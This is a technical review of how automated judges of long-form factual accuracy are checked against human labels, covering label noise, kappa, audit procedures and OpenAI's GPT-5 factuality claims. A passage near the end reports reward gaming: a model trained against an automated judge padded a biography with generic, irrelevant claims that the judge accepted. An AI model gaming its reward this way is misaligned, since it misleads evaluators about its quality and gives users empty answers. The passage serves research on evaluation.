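s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

Suppose the list for Orla Venning has ten equally important facts. The biography from section 1 states four of them correctly, gets her birth year wrong and omits the other five. Its score is (4 − 2)/(4 + 5 + 2), or 0.18. If it had omitted the birth year too, it would have scored 4/10, or 0.40. The full measure calculates s separately for critical, valuable and background facts and weights the results 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

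The best of 14 models reached 58.7%, which suggests that omissions are a substantial problem. However, the dataset has no human verdicts on answers, so it cannot be used to check the automated judge's decisions.

### Summaries and single claims

Older fact-checking research has produced many human labels. FEVER, a dataset from 2018, has more than 185,000 labelled claims, several times as many as the four datasets in the first table combined. Researchers have also collected many human verdicts on whether summaries are faithful to their source documents. The shortage would be much smaller if these labels could validate a judge of long-form answers.

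*Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018) describes the FEVER task, in which a system receives one claim, searches Wikipedia, and labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Wang and colleagues still use these three labels for long answers. A FEVER system must also return up to five sentences of evidence, and its answer counts as correct only if the label is right and those sentences cover the evidence that annotators identified. This is stricter than comparing labels alone, and it exposes a judge that reaches the correct verdict without finding adequate support.

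Summary datasets test the related skill of deciding whether a given text supports a given claim. Any judge of long-form answers needs this skill once it has found its evidence. When a model answers from documents the user has supplied, this skill is most of what the judge needs, so labels on summaries are fairly good evidence of how well the judge will perform.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies four judges of long-form factuality to summaries, and adds the source document to the evidence that each judge would otherwise have taken from the web. An open-ended answer, such as a biography of Orla Venning, has no source document, so the judge has to find the evidence itself.

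The judge must also extract the claims, whereas in FEVER they are already written. In Liu and colleagues' study, 13% of the claims extracted by SAFE were incomplete, about half of them because they were missing a condition. For example, one answer stated that the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the price fall without the condition, so a person labelling that claim would not be judging what the model wrote.

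A rough calculation shows how much these earlier steps could matter. Let e be the share of claims that a judge extracts properly, r the share of those for which it finds adequate evidence, and v the share of those that it then labels correctly. All three steps succeed for a share e × r × v of the claims. Datasets of summaries mainly measure v. If v is 0.95, e is 0.87, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, and r is assumed to be 0.80, the product is 0.66. The judge's labels may be right more often than that, since it can reach the correct label by luck after a poor search. But a score of 95% on summaries would not reveal any of the failures in the first two steps.

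The errors may also differ, because the people who wrote FEVER's claims often made them false by altering a sentence from Wikipedia, whereas a language model makes mistakes as it composes a text. Min and colleagues found that precision fell towards the end of the biographies for all three systems. They suggest that models mention well-known facts first and that early mistakes lead to later ones. Isolated claims cannot reproduce that pattern because they have no position in an answer.

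Huang and colleagues found some evidence that fact-checking methods can transfer badly. They tested four existing pipelines, designed mainly for simple factual claims, on DeepFact-Bench. The pipelines were right on 52.5 to 58.5% of the test sentences. Given the composition of the test set, labelling every sentence "supported" would have been right on about 59%. They attribute the poor results largely to the pipelines reading short search excerpts when the evidence is spread across whole papers, and often defaulting to "unsupported" when a search fails. Their own verifier, which reads documents in full, reached 83.4% with the same underlying model. Even a large set of labelled single claims would not have exposed this weakness, because one matching sentence is often enough to check a simple claim.

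## How often the human labels are wrong or disputed

Automated judges are scored against human labels, so a judge that gets a claim right is marked wrong if the label is wrong. Researchers usually look for such errors by having two people label the same claims and measuring how often they agree.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of claims to which two annotators give the same label. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because even careless annotators will then agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

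κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator used the labels at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators label 100 claims from an older model and 100 from a newer, more accurate one.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "supported" | 45 | 88 |
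| Only annotator A chooses "supported" | 5 | 5 |
| Only annotator B chooses "supported" | 5 | 5 |
| Both choose "not supported" | 45 | 2 |
| Raw agreement (p_o) | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement (p_e) | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

For the newer model, each annotator marks 93 claims as supported, so p_e = 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87. Between them, the annotators mark 12 different claims as not supported, but they agree on only two. The labels are therefore a poor guide to which of the newer model's claims are wrong, even though raw agreement is the same for both models. This problem gets worse as models make fewer errors.

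Even a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct. If two annotators overlook the same table in an encyclopedia, they will agree on a wrong label.

### Disagreements over the FActScore biographies

Min and colleagues gave a tenth of their tasks to two annotators, whose raw agreement was 96% for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. They don't report kappa, but it can be roughly estimated from the overall shares of the three labels (supported, not supported and irrelevant) as 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73, assuming both annotators used the labels at the same rates. Agreement was high for all three systems but lowest for PerplexityAI, which had the highest factual precision.

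Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements to claims whose support is debatable. One such claim was that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article calls him one, but he commercialised the metal detector rather than inventing it. Another was that the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer, though he had produced only one music video.

Annotators' mistakes caused 21% of the disagreements. Since the annotators disagreed on about 9% of claims, one of them made a mistake on roughly 2% of claims, or about 1% per annotator. This estimate leaves out any mistake that both annotators made.

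Min and colleagues also inspected 30 of PerplexityAI's "not supported" claims and found that three of the labels (10%) were annotation errors. Typically the information was in Wikipedia but not on the person's own page. For example, only the page on the newspaper *Românul* mentions that Zamfir Arbore worked there. With so small a sample, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. If it is 10%, correcting the errors would raise PerplexityAI's score by only about one percentage point, since "not supported" claims made up 12% of its total. Min and colleagues did not inspect any "supported" labels, so they could not find claims wrongly labelled as supported.

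A separate check of 30 ChatGPT claims about obscure people, all labelled unsupported, found three that other websites supported. Wikipedia did not support them, so the labels were correct under the study's rules.

### Label errors in fourteen benchmarks

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for label errors in 14 benchmarks for fact-checking models, 11 of which make up the LLM-AggreFact collection. Each example has a document, a statement, and a label for whether the document supports the statement. As with the summary datasets, the checker doesn't have to search for evidence.

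They first used a language model to discard statements that nobody could verify, such as one that began with an unexplained "This". That removed about 42% of the examples. After dropping statements that closely copied the document and balancing the two labels, they had 1,749 examples.

Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) then gave a verdict and an explanation for each example. At least one model contradicted the human label in 40% of cases. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the explanations for completeness, coherence and sound reasoning. Only the 344 examples that passed all three tests, a fifth of the total, went to human reviewers.

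Two of the researchers reviewed each example, which took about four minutes. They recorded whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, they classed the original label as wrong. If both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, they classed the case as a model error, and they classed all other cases as ambiguous. The reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the examples at first, so they rechecked many of the disagreements to rule out their own mistakes.

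They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749), 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%) and 68 model errors. The model was clearly wrong in only a fifth of the cases they reviewed. They sorted the ambiguous examples by main cause.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | What makes the label uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document is incomplete or indirect, for example when the statement has a full name and the document only a surname |
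| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence has more than one reasonable reading |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The label depends on outside knowledge, such as that "Red Devils" means Manchester United |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The label depends on how much rounding is acceptable, for example 1,000 for 1,000.3 |

The remaining 2.5% fit none of these kinds.

Judging by the counts before and after correction, more than half of the wrong labels had marked a supported statement as unsupported. The errors that Min and colleagues found were of the same kind. Annotators make this error when they overlook evidence. The detection method may also have contributed to the imbalance, because most of the models tended to call doubtful statements supported.

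The 6.7% is a minimum for this set, since nobody reviewed the other 1,405 labels and some may also be wrong. Seo and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate for the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) also uses a group of language models to look for label errors, and compares the models' labels with those of experts and crowd workers.

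### How label errors change a judge's score

Suppose a judge is right on a share a of claims and the human labels are wrong on a share e. If there are only two labels and the errors are independent, the judge matches the human label when both are right or both are wrong. Its observed accuracy is therefore

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 6.7% of labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 93.3% against them. The table also shows error rates of 2% and 39.2%. The 39.2% is how often experts were wrong in a study described below.

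| True accuracy of the judge | Observed, 2% of labels wrong | Observed, 6.7% wrong | Observed, 39.2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.0% | 93.3% | 60.8% |
| 95% | 93.2% | 89.0% | 59.7% |
| 90% | 88.4% | 84.6% | 58.6% |
| 80% | 78.8% | 76.0% | 56.5% |

Label errors also shrink the measured difference between two judges, multiplying the true difference by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. A true gap of 20 points appears as about 17 when 6.7% of labels are wrong, and as about 4 when 39.2% are wrong. A gap of 4 points could easily go undetected on a small test set.

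The formula treats the judge and the annotators alike, so a single agreement rate can't show which is more accurate. When OpenAI validated its judge for GPT-5, people agreed with the judge's verdicts 75% of the time. This would happen if the judge were perfect and the people were right 75% of the time, or the other way round, or if both were right about 85% of the time. To tell which, OpenAI would need separate evidence of how accurate the people were.

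Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test against experts' readings. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports that unreliable readings make a test look less accurate than it is, and proposes a correction based on kappa. It recommends measuring kappa within the study by having several experts interpret the same data.

The ranking of judges changed when Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth out of nine. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4, and two other general-purpose models also overtook MiniCheck. Independent label errors should not change the ranking, because observed accuracy still rises with true accuracy as long as fewer than half the labels are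 wrong.

The ambiguous examples help explain the change. On those examples alone, judged against the original labels, MiniCheck ranked first with a score of 30.9, while o1 scored 9.4. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks follow slightly different conventions for doubtful cases. If so, MiniCheck originally placed second partly because it matched those conventions better.

However, the way Seo and colleagues selected examples for review probably favoured the general-purpose models. Reviewers saw an example only if a general-purpose model had contradicted its label, so similar models were likely to score badly on the ambiguous examples and gain most from the changes. Seo and colleagues left the four models used for detection out of the ranking, but o1 is closely related to one of them, o3-mini. Reviewers could not see label errors that only MiniCheck would have exposed. MiniCheck also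 lost two of its three places by less than two points. The study gives good evidence that label errors can change a close ranking, but weaker evidence that MiniCheck belongs in fifth place.

### Testing experts against known answers

Measuring how often annotators are right overall requires claims whose correct labels the researchers already know, so agreement rates and reviews of suspicious labels are not enough. Huang and colleagues included such claims when they built DeepFact-Bench, their dataset of sentences from AI-written research reports. About a quarter of the sentences each expert labelled were hidden test claims.

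Most of the unsupported test claims were report sentences that the researchers had altered to introduce an error, following patterns they had seen in model failures. One alteration swapped the findings of two papers. Another changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300. A third presented one of several factors behind students' listening scores as the main one. For the supported claims, the researchers chose narrow statements with a citation, then had a language model and a person confirm that the cited source supported them.

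The experts had picked the reports they felt most confident about, and they knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Even so, they labelled only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. When they later saw how the researchers had made the claims, they accepted 99.3% of the intended answers, so errors in the answer key do not explain the low score.

But the hidden claims were not typical of the reports. Of the 143 in the test set, 120 were altered, so an annotator who marked everything "unsupported" would have scored 84%. The experts got 87 right, which means they caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 planted errors (53% to 73%), depending on how many of the 23 supported claims they labelled correctly.

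The experts' accuracy on ordinary sentences could have been much higher, because only 27% of those were unsupported. An expert who accepted every supported sentence and caught 53% of the unsupported ones would be right about 87% of the time. Real errors may also be easier or harder to spot than planted ones. The 60.8% figure is good evidence that specialists working alone overlook subtle errors, but it is not an estimate of how many labels in a typical expert dataset are wrong.

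### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues responded to this result by making the labels open to revision. Their procedure, called audit-then-score, has five steps.

1. Experts label the claims on their own, which produces the first version of the dataset.
2. An automated verifier checks every claim and gives a verdict with its evidence.
3. Wherever the verdict differs from the current label, an auditor compares the verifier's evidence with the reasons for that label.
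4. If the verifier's case is stronger, the auditor changes the label and records the new reasons.
5. The researchers score the verifier against the revised labels.

A better verifier can then start another round. In the study, the experts audited three verifiers in turn: SmolAgents, an existing agent framework, on GPT-4.1; the researchers' own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, on GPT-4.1; and DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. Label accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to about 86%, and finally to 90.9%, which left 13 of the 143 claims with a wrong label.

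A breakdown of the hidden claims shows how the experts used the verifier's advice. Its totals match the first audit. Huang and colleagues give percentages, which are converted to counts here.

| Before the audit | Claims | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong, verifier right | 40 | Expert corrected 32 |
| Expert right, verifier wrong | 23 | Expert changed 4 to a wrong label |
| Both wrong | 16 | All 16 still wrong |
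| Both right | 64 | All 64 still right |

The experts did not simply defer to the verifier. They rejected 19 of its 23 wrong suggestions and reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 73% for the verifier alone. The procedure covers only disagreements, so it missed the 16 claims that both got wrong. Such errors remain until a later verifier contradicts the label.

These counts also test the label-noise formula. The verifier was right on 73% of the claims and the labels were wrong on 39%, so the formula predicts that they would match on 55%. They matched on 80 of the 143 claims, or 56%. The errors on these claims were therefore close to independent, and measuring the verifier against the experts' first labels would have understated its accuracy by 17 points. Errors may overlap more on other data, since people and verifiers may both miss evidence that is hard to find. A judge that made the same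 mistakes as the annotators would score 100% against their labels.

The experts returned to the same claims in every round, so some of the rise to 90.9% may have come from looking again rather than from the verifiers' evidence. How much is unclear, because the study had no comparison group that rechecked its labels without a verifier.

Repeated audits may also bias the labels towards the verifier's verdicts. The experts accepted four of the 23 wrong suggestions (17%) in the first audit, and later verifiers may make more persuasive mistakes. Two versions of DeepFact-Eval helped to revise the labels, and both then scored at least 14 points higher on the dataset than the best competing system, GPT-Researcher, which was not used to revise them.

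Some of that lead is probably real, because the verifiers could not change the correct answers to the hidden claims, and no competing system did better than DeepFact-Eval on those claims. The other 478 test sentences have no independent answer key. About a month after the audits, the experts relabelled sentences of this kind and matched their earlier decisions 92.7% of the time. But they could see all the verifiers' verdicts while relabelling, so the check measures consistency better than accuracy.

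Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could tune the dataset to a verifier's reasoning style or search habits. They tried requiring both the expert and a model auditor to approve each change. This raised accuracy on the hidden claims from 86% to 88% in the second audit, but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third. They plan to use model auditors for most updates and to bring experts back once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

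### Re-examining only the disagreements

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on three older datasets and had people re-examine cases where it disagreed with the existing labels. On SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with paper abstracts, it matched 159 of 188 labels (84.6%). In 12 of the 29 disagreements, the abstract did not support the label. For instance, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labelled as supported, but the abstract found no convincing link only for common variants of the gene and suggested a higher risk for a rare one.

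Experts then compared the evidence from both sides in the other 17 cases without knowing which side it came from. They favoured the SciFact label in six, favoured the verifier in four and could not decide on seven. Huang and colleagues applied the verifier's 40% success rate in the ten decided cases to all 17, which gave it about seven more correct answers. Counting these and the 12 cases with faulty labels as correct raised its estimated accuracy to 178 of 188, or 94.7%.

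This estimate depends on generous assumptions. It uses the experts' preference in ten cases to decide how all 17 count, and it treats labels with poor evidence as wrong, though they may be correct. If we count as corrections only the four cases in which the experts sided with the verifier, the verifier's accuracy is 86.7%.

On Factcheck-Bench, the verifier disagreed with 36 of 200 labels. The researchers re-examined these and attributed 32 to problems with the labels or to ambiguous claims. They report that the verifier's estimated accuracy rose from 82.0% to 93.0%. Counting all 32 in its favour would give 98%, but when a claim is ambiguous, neither the verifier nor the label is clearly right. One disputed claim was that China's Olympic success since the 1980s has been "remarkable", which the researchers judged too subjective to verify.

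The verifier's verdict differed from the ExpertQA label even more often, on 90 of 200 sentences. Experts relabelled 30 of these without seeing the verdict or the original label, and agreed with the verifier on 28. The experts could use language-model tools, so their judgement was not fully independent of the kind of system being tested.

All of these re-examinations can only raise the verifier's estimated accuracy, because they can change a disagreement with the label in its favour but still count every agreement as correct, even if both are wrong. If 5% of the 159 matching SciFact labels were wrong, the verifier would have about eight fewer correct answers, and its accuracy would fall from 94.7% to about 90%.

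Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) describes it as the traditional way of dealing with an imperfect reference test. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* devotes an appendix to the problems with discrepant resolution.

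Rechecking disputed labels can have a large effect on measured accuracy. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*, a test for one respiratory bacterium initially detected 91% of the positive samples and correctly identified 96% of the negative ones. Both figures rose to 100% after the researchers retested the samples on which the test and the reference method disagreed.

*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports a more careful approach. The study used a third test on 86 disagreements, which favoured the new system in 64% of them. It still did not reclassify any results, because the third test was used only on disagreements and could itself be wrong. Huang and colleagues could have got a fairer estimate for SciFact by also having experts relabel a random sample of the 159 claims on which the verifier and the dataset agreed.

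## How automated judges are checked against human labels

VeriScore, the judge that Song and colleagues built, follows the usual three steps. A language model reads the answer one sentence at a time and extracts the checkable claims. VeriScore then sends each claim to Google as a query, and a model gives a verdict by comparing the claim with the search results. Rajendhran and colleagues found that an average answer had 14 sentences and 23 claims, so scoring it takes about 60 model calls and searches in total, and roughly 100 seconds.

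A mistake at any step can lead to a wrong verdict. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that one version of FActScore's judge had labelled wrongly. In 70% of cases the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence, and in another 17% other passages distracted the model from the right one. Only one of the 30 mistakes was a plain misjudgement of the right passage. Some claims can't be checked against a single passage. For example, the judge may have to read an actor's whole page and find no mention of a film to reject the claim that the actor appeared in it.

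Researchers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels claim by claim, or by comparing the average score it gives a model with the average from the human labels. The claim-by-claim comparison works only if the judge and the people label the same list of claims, so researchers usually give the judge a list that people have already corrected. This doesn't test the automated extraction of claims, which can be unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of them.

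A judge's average can match the human average even when many of its verdicts are wrong, so comparing averages is not a sufficient check, although published comparisons of models consist of averages. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are supported, and the judge rejects 20 of those and accepts 20 of the 40 unsupported claims. It reports a precision of 60%, which is correct, but 40 of its verdicts are wrong.

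### FActScore's judge

Min and colleagues tested several versions of their judge on the labelled biographies. The simplest asks a language model whether a claim is true, without giving it any evidence. The second gives the model five passages from the person's Wikipedia page before asking. The third hides each word of the claim in turn and uses a different model to estimate, from Wikipedia, how likely the hidden word is. The fourth accepts a claim only if the second and third both accept it. The model asked for verdicts was either ChatGPT or Inst-LLaMA, a small open model tuned to follow instructions.

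Each cell in the table gives the average precision the judge reports, followed in brackets by the judge's F1 at finding unsupported claims. F1 combines the share of the judge's rejections that are correct with the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 (52) | 50.0 (45) | 50.0 (26) |
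| Inst-LLaMA with retrieval | 56.6 (79) | 75.4 (62) | 71.6 (51) |
| Inst-LLaMA, combined version | 41.1 (83) | 58.7 (71) | 61.6 (53) |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6 (88) | 65.1 (80) | 72.3 (66) |

Random guessing comes within 8.3 points of the human average for both InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Inst-LLaMA with retrieval is further off, by 14.1 and 17.1 points respectively, although it is much better at identifying unsupported claims. On PerplexityAI it is off by only 0.1 points, but its F1 for identifying unsupported claims is 51. If it rejected about as many claims as people did, only about half of its rejections were right.

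Min and colleagues report an error of under 2% for their automated judge, but this holds for all three models only if a different version of the judge is used for PerplexityAI. The combined version of Inst-LLaMA came within 1.4 points of the human average for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT with retrieval was 0.8 points off for PerplexityAI, but 5.1 points too high for InstructGPT and 6.8 too high for ChatGPT. No version stayed within 2 points on all three. Someone evaluating a new model has no human average to help them choose a version, and Min and colleagues recommend running both versions and reporting how well they correlate.

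ChatGPT with retrieval judged single claims better than the combined Inst-LLaMA on all three sets of biographies. But most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, which inflated the average score. Inst-LLaMA made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and happened to cancel out for two of the models being evaluated.

The two recommended versions correlate at 0.99 across twelve models and a set of human-written biographies. A high correlation is easy to reach when the scores range from below 20% to above 70%. Lage and Ostermann list the scores for ten of the models, and GPT-4 gets 73.1 from the ChatGPT version and 59.9 from the Inst-LLaMA version. The ChatGPT version scores GPT-4 1.5 points higher than ChatGPT, while the Inst-LLaMA version scores it 0.5 points lower.

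Min and colleagues also checked whether each version ranked the three labelled models correctly. This is an easy test, because three models can be ranked in only six ways and the gaps between successive human averages were 16 and 13 points. Inst-LLaMA with retrieval still failed, placing ChatGPT above PerplexityAI.

### Why judges shrink the differences between models

Let p be a model's true precision, a the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and b the share of false claims that it accepts. "True" here means that a labeller who made no mistakes would call the claim supported. The precision that the judge reports is

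q = a·p + b·(1 − p) = b + (a − b)·p

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true claims (a = 0.9) and 30% of false ones (b = 0.3). If half of a model's claims are true, the judge accepts 45 true claims and 15 false ones in every hundred, for a score of 60%. If 90% of another model's claims are true, it accepts 81 true claims and 3 false ones, for a score of 84%. The real gap between the two models is 40 points, but their scores differ by only 24. This judge multiplies every gap by a − b, which is 0.6.

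The reported precision equals the true precision only when p is b/(b + 1 − a), which is 75% for this judge. A researcher who validated the judge on a model with 75% precision would find no error in the average, but the judge would still overestimate the weaker model's precision by 10 points and underestimate the stronger model's by 6. Something similar may have happened with the combined version of Inst-LLaMA, whose errors balanced for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. PerplexityAI's biographies contained more supported claims that the judge could wrongly reject, and PerplexityAI's score came out too low.

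Lage and Ostermann's study provides further evidence of this shrinkage. They had four openly available models label the human-corrected claims from 2023 and compared the models' averages with the human ones.

| Source of the verdicts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Gap, InstructGPT to PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | 29.0 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 18.5 |
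| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 17.2 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 9.8 |

All four shrink the 29-point gap, to between a third and two-thirds of its size. The two versions that Min and colleagues recommend shrink it less, to 24.7 points for ChatGPT with retrieval and 20.5 for the combined Inst-LLaMA. (In their text, Lage and Ostermann describe some of the errors as pointing the other way. The directions given here follow from the scores in their table.)

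All four open models also rank the three systems correctly, even though Olmo's score for InstructGPT is 24.6 points too high. A correct ranking therefore doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Qwen's score is 0.3 points off for InstructGPT but 18.9 points too low for PerplexityAI, so checking the judges on InstructGPT alone would have made Qwen look like the best of the four.

Lage and Ostermann added up each judge's three errors and chose Gemma, whose total was 12.2 points. The two recommended versions of the original judge had totals of 12.7 and 11.7. Gemma did about as well on this test, and because anyone can download it for free, outsiders can repeat an evaluation more easily.

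The result is less certain for the complete pipeline, in which Olmo extracts the claims and Gemma labels them. Gemma gave ChatGPT's labelled biographies a score of 60.0, but the complete pipeline gave ChatGPT 46.5 on biographies of other people. Both original versions scored ChatGPT higher on the second set than on the first, so the change of subjects doesn't explain the drop. A more likely cause is that Olmo's claims differ from the ones people had corrected. Lage and Ostermann had tested the extraction by measuring how close Olmo's claims were in meaning to the corrected ones, but two claims can be very close in meaning and still deserve different labels, for example if one has the wrong year.

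### When the ranking reverses

If a and b are the same for every model and a is larger than b, a more precise model always gets a higher score, though the gap between models' scores is smaller than the gap in their precision. The order can change if the judge's error rates differ between models.

Take a model X with a true precision of 80% and a model Y with 70%.

| Model and situation | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Reported precision |
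|---|---|---|---|
| X, usual rates | 90% | 70% | 78% |
| Y, usual rates | 90% | 70% | 72% |
| Y, if its errors are harder to spot | 90% | 40% | 81% |
| X, if evidence for its facts is harder to find | 80% | 70% | 70% |

Y overtakes X if the judge either rejects fewer than 50% of Y's false claims or accepts fewer than 82.5% of X's true ones, even if nothing else changes.

The second threshold becomes easier to cross as models improve, because most of their claims are true. If two models have precisions of 95% and 90%, the judge would report 87% and 84% at the usual rates. The better model would lose that lead if the share of its true claims that the judge accepts fell by just over 3 percentage points. The weaker model would catch up through undetected errors only if the judge accepted 60% of its false claims instead of 30%. A comparison between two accurate models with similar precision therefore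 depends mainly on how reliably the judge confirms true claims.

The reversal that Min and colleagues found is evidence that such differences occur, because Inst-LLaMA with retrieval would not be expected to score ChatGPT above PerplexityAI if its error rates were the same on both sets of biographies. They suggest that the best version of their judge depends on how closely a text resembles human writing and how complex its language is. A judge that relies on name associations could also miss a larger share of some models' mistakes. Three of Min and colleagues' methods accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, probably because of his name, but the hidden-word method rejected it after finding a passage that calls him a Canadian architect.

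Training a model against an automated judge could create a gap between the judge's verdicts and human labels. Amatya and colleagues re-ran FactGRPO, a training method that rewards a model for claims an automated judge accepts. When they asked one of the resulting models for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it had no information on him and then described what garden designers do in general. The factuality part of the reward was 0.93, out of a maximum just below 1. Nearly every verdict was correct if only truth matters, but the human labellers of FActScore also counted irrelevant claims against an answer, and by that standard the judge accepted almost everything it should have rejected. The reward favours such claims, but there is less evidence so far that training on it makes them more common, because they appeared in about as many biographies from the other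 models that wrote at length.

### An audit of VeriScore

As part of the same study, Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore's verdicts by hand. They drew 150 claims that VeriScore had accepted and 150 that it had rejected, with 50 claims from each of six models. Two of the researchers labelled the claims independently, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. One of them revised some labels after a check found blanks and violations of the labelling rules. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

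| Comparison | Claims | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator and VeriScore | 261 | 80% | 0.58 |
| Second annotator and VeriScore | 289 | 75% | 0.49 |
| First and second annotator | 261 | 78% | 0.50 |
| Annotators' consensus and VeriScore | 203 | 84% | 0.65 |

VeriScore agreed with each annotator about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. This partly reflects how much the annotators differed, though researchers sometimes take such a result as a sign that an automated judge is as good as a person. The 84% figure covers only the 203 claims that both annotators labelled the same way. It excludes the 58 claims they disputed, which are probably harder.

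On those 203 claims, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. Combined with its overall accuracy of 84%, these figures imply that it accepted about 122 claims, 4 of them wrongly, and rejected about 81, 28 of them wrongly. Nearly all its mistakes therefore lower the score, and Amatya and colleagues conclude that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, an underestimate. VeriScore gave the untrained model's biographies a precision of 35%, but the true figure would be about 57% if the same error rates held for all the claims in them.

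The 97% and 65% can't simply be carried over to other models, because they are shares of VeriScore's verdicts, and such shares change with the precision of the model under test even if the judge behaves the same way. The judge in the worked example accepts 90% of true claims and rejects 70% of false ones. On a model with a precision of 50%, it is right about 75% of the claims it accepts and 88% of those it rejects. On a model with a precision of 90%, the figures are 96% and 44%. More than half of its rejections are then mistakes because so few of the model's claims are false.

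The audit mainly tests VeriScore's last step. Annotators labelled each claim using only the search results they were shown, up to ten per claim. If those results didn't show whether a claim was true, it counted as unsupported. So if VeriScore rejected a true claim because the search had found nothing useful, the rejection would count as correct. The sample is also too small to show whether VeriScore's error rates differ between the six models, which readers would need to know before trusting its ranking of them.

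The annotators also checked the language model that Amatya and colleagues used to filter out irrelevant claims. They found that 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. The drop of 4 to 15 points in precision after filtering therefore overstates how much irrelevant claims had inflated the scores.

Researchers who build a faster judge may check it mainly against an older one. Rajendhran and colleagues trained VeriFastScore on VeriScore's output to extract and label all the claims in an answer in a single pass, which made scoring 6.6 times as fast. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for whole models. It found 66% of VeriScore's claims and gave them the same label, gave another 17.6% a different label, and missed 15%. The paper also reports a human evaluation that supports the quality of its output. But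 the correlations measure only how closely VeriFastScore copies VeriScore, so they could be high even if both judges rejected many true claims.

### How developers support claims of fewer errors

In the test on ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI reported alongside GPT-5 in August 2025, the size of the improvement depended on which two models were compared and which unit was counted.

| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
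|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 12.7% | 4.5% | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| Answers with at least one major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The factual error rate falls from o3 to gpt-5-thinking by 65% when measured by claim and 78% when measured by answer. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the faster model that answers most questions, it falls by 26% by claim and 44% by answer.

OpenAI didn't name the grader or publish the conversations, answers or verdicts, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The only validation is that people agreed with the grader 75% of the time.

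The 75% agreement rate is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the claims for the human check. The grader found errors in 4.5 to 12.9% of claims, depending on the model. If the checked claims were typical, the grader rejected at most 13% of them, so a person must have reported an error that the grader did not in at least 12%. OpenAI's view that the grader caught more real errors than people did could then be right only if many of the people's objections were mistaken. But OpenAI may have picked more of the claims that the grader rejected, or used harder prompts, in which case agreement on typical claims could be well above 75%.

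The low error rates show that the grader wrongly rejected few true claims, but they don't show how many errors it missed. A grader that wrongly rejected 10% of true claims would produce an error rate of about 10% even for a perfect model. The measured rate for gpt-5-thinking was 4.5%, so the grader can have rejected no more than about 5% of that model's true claims. But the measured rate would also be 4.5% if the true rate were 9% and the grader caught half of the errors.

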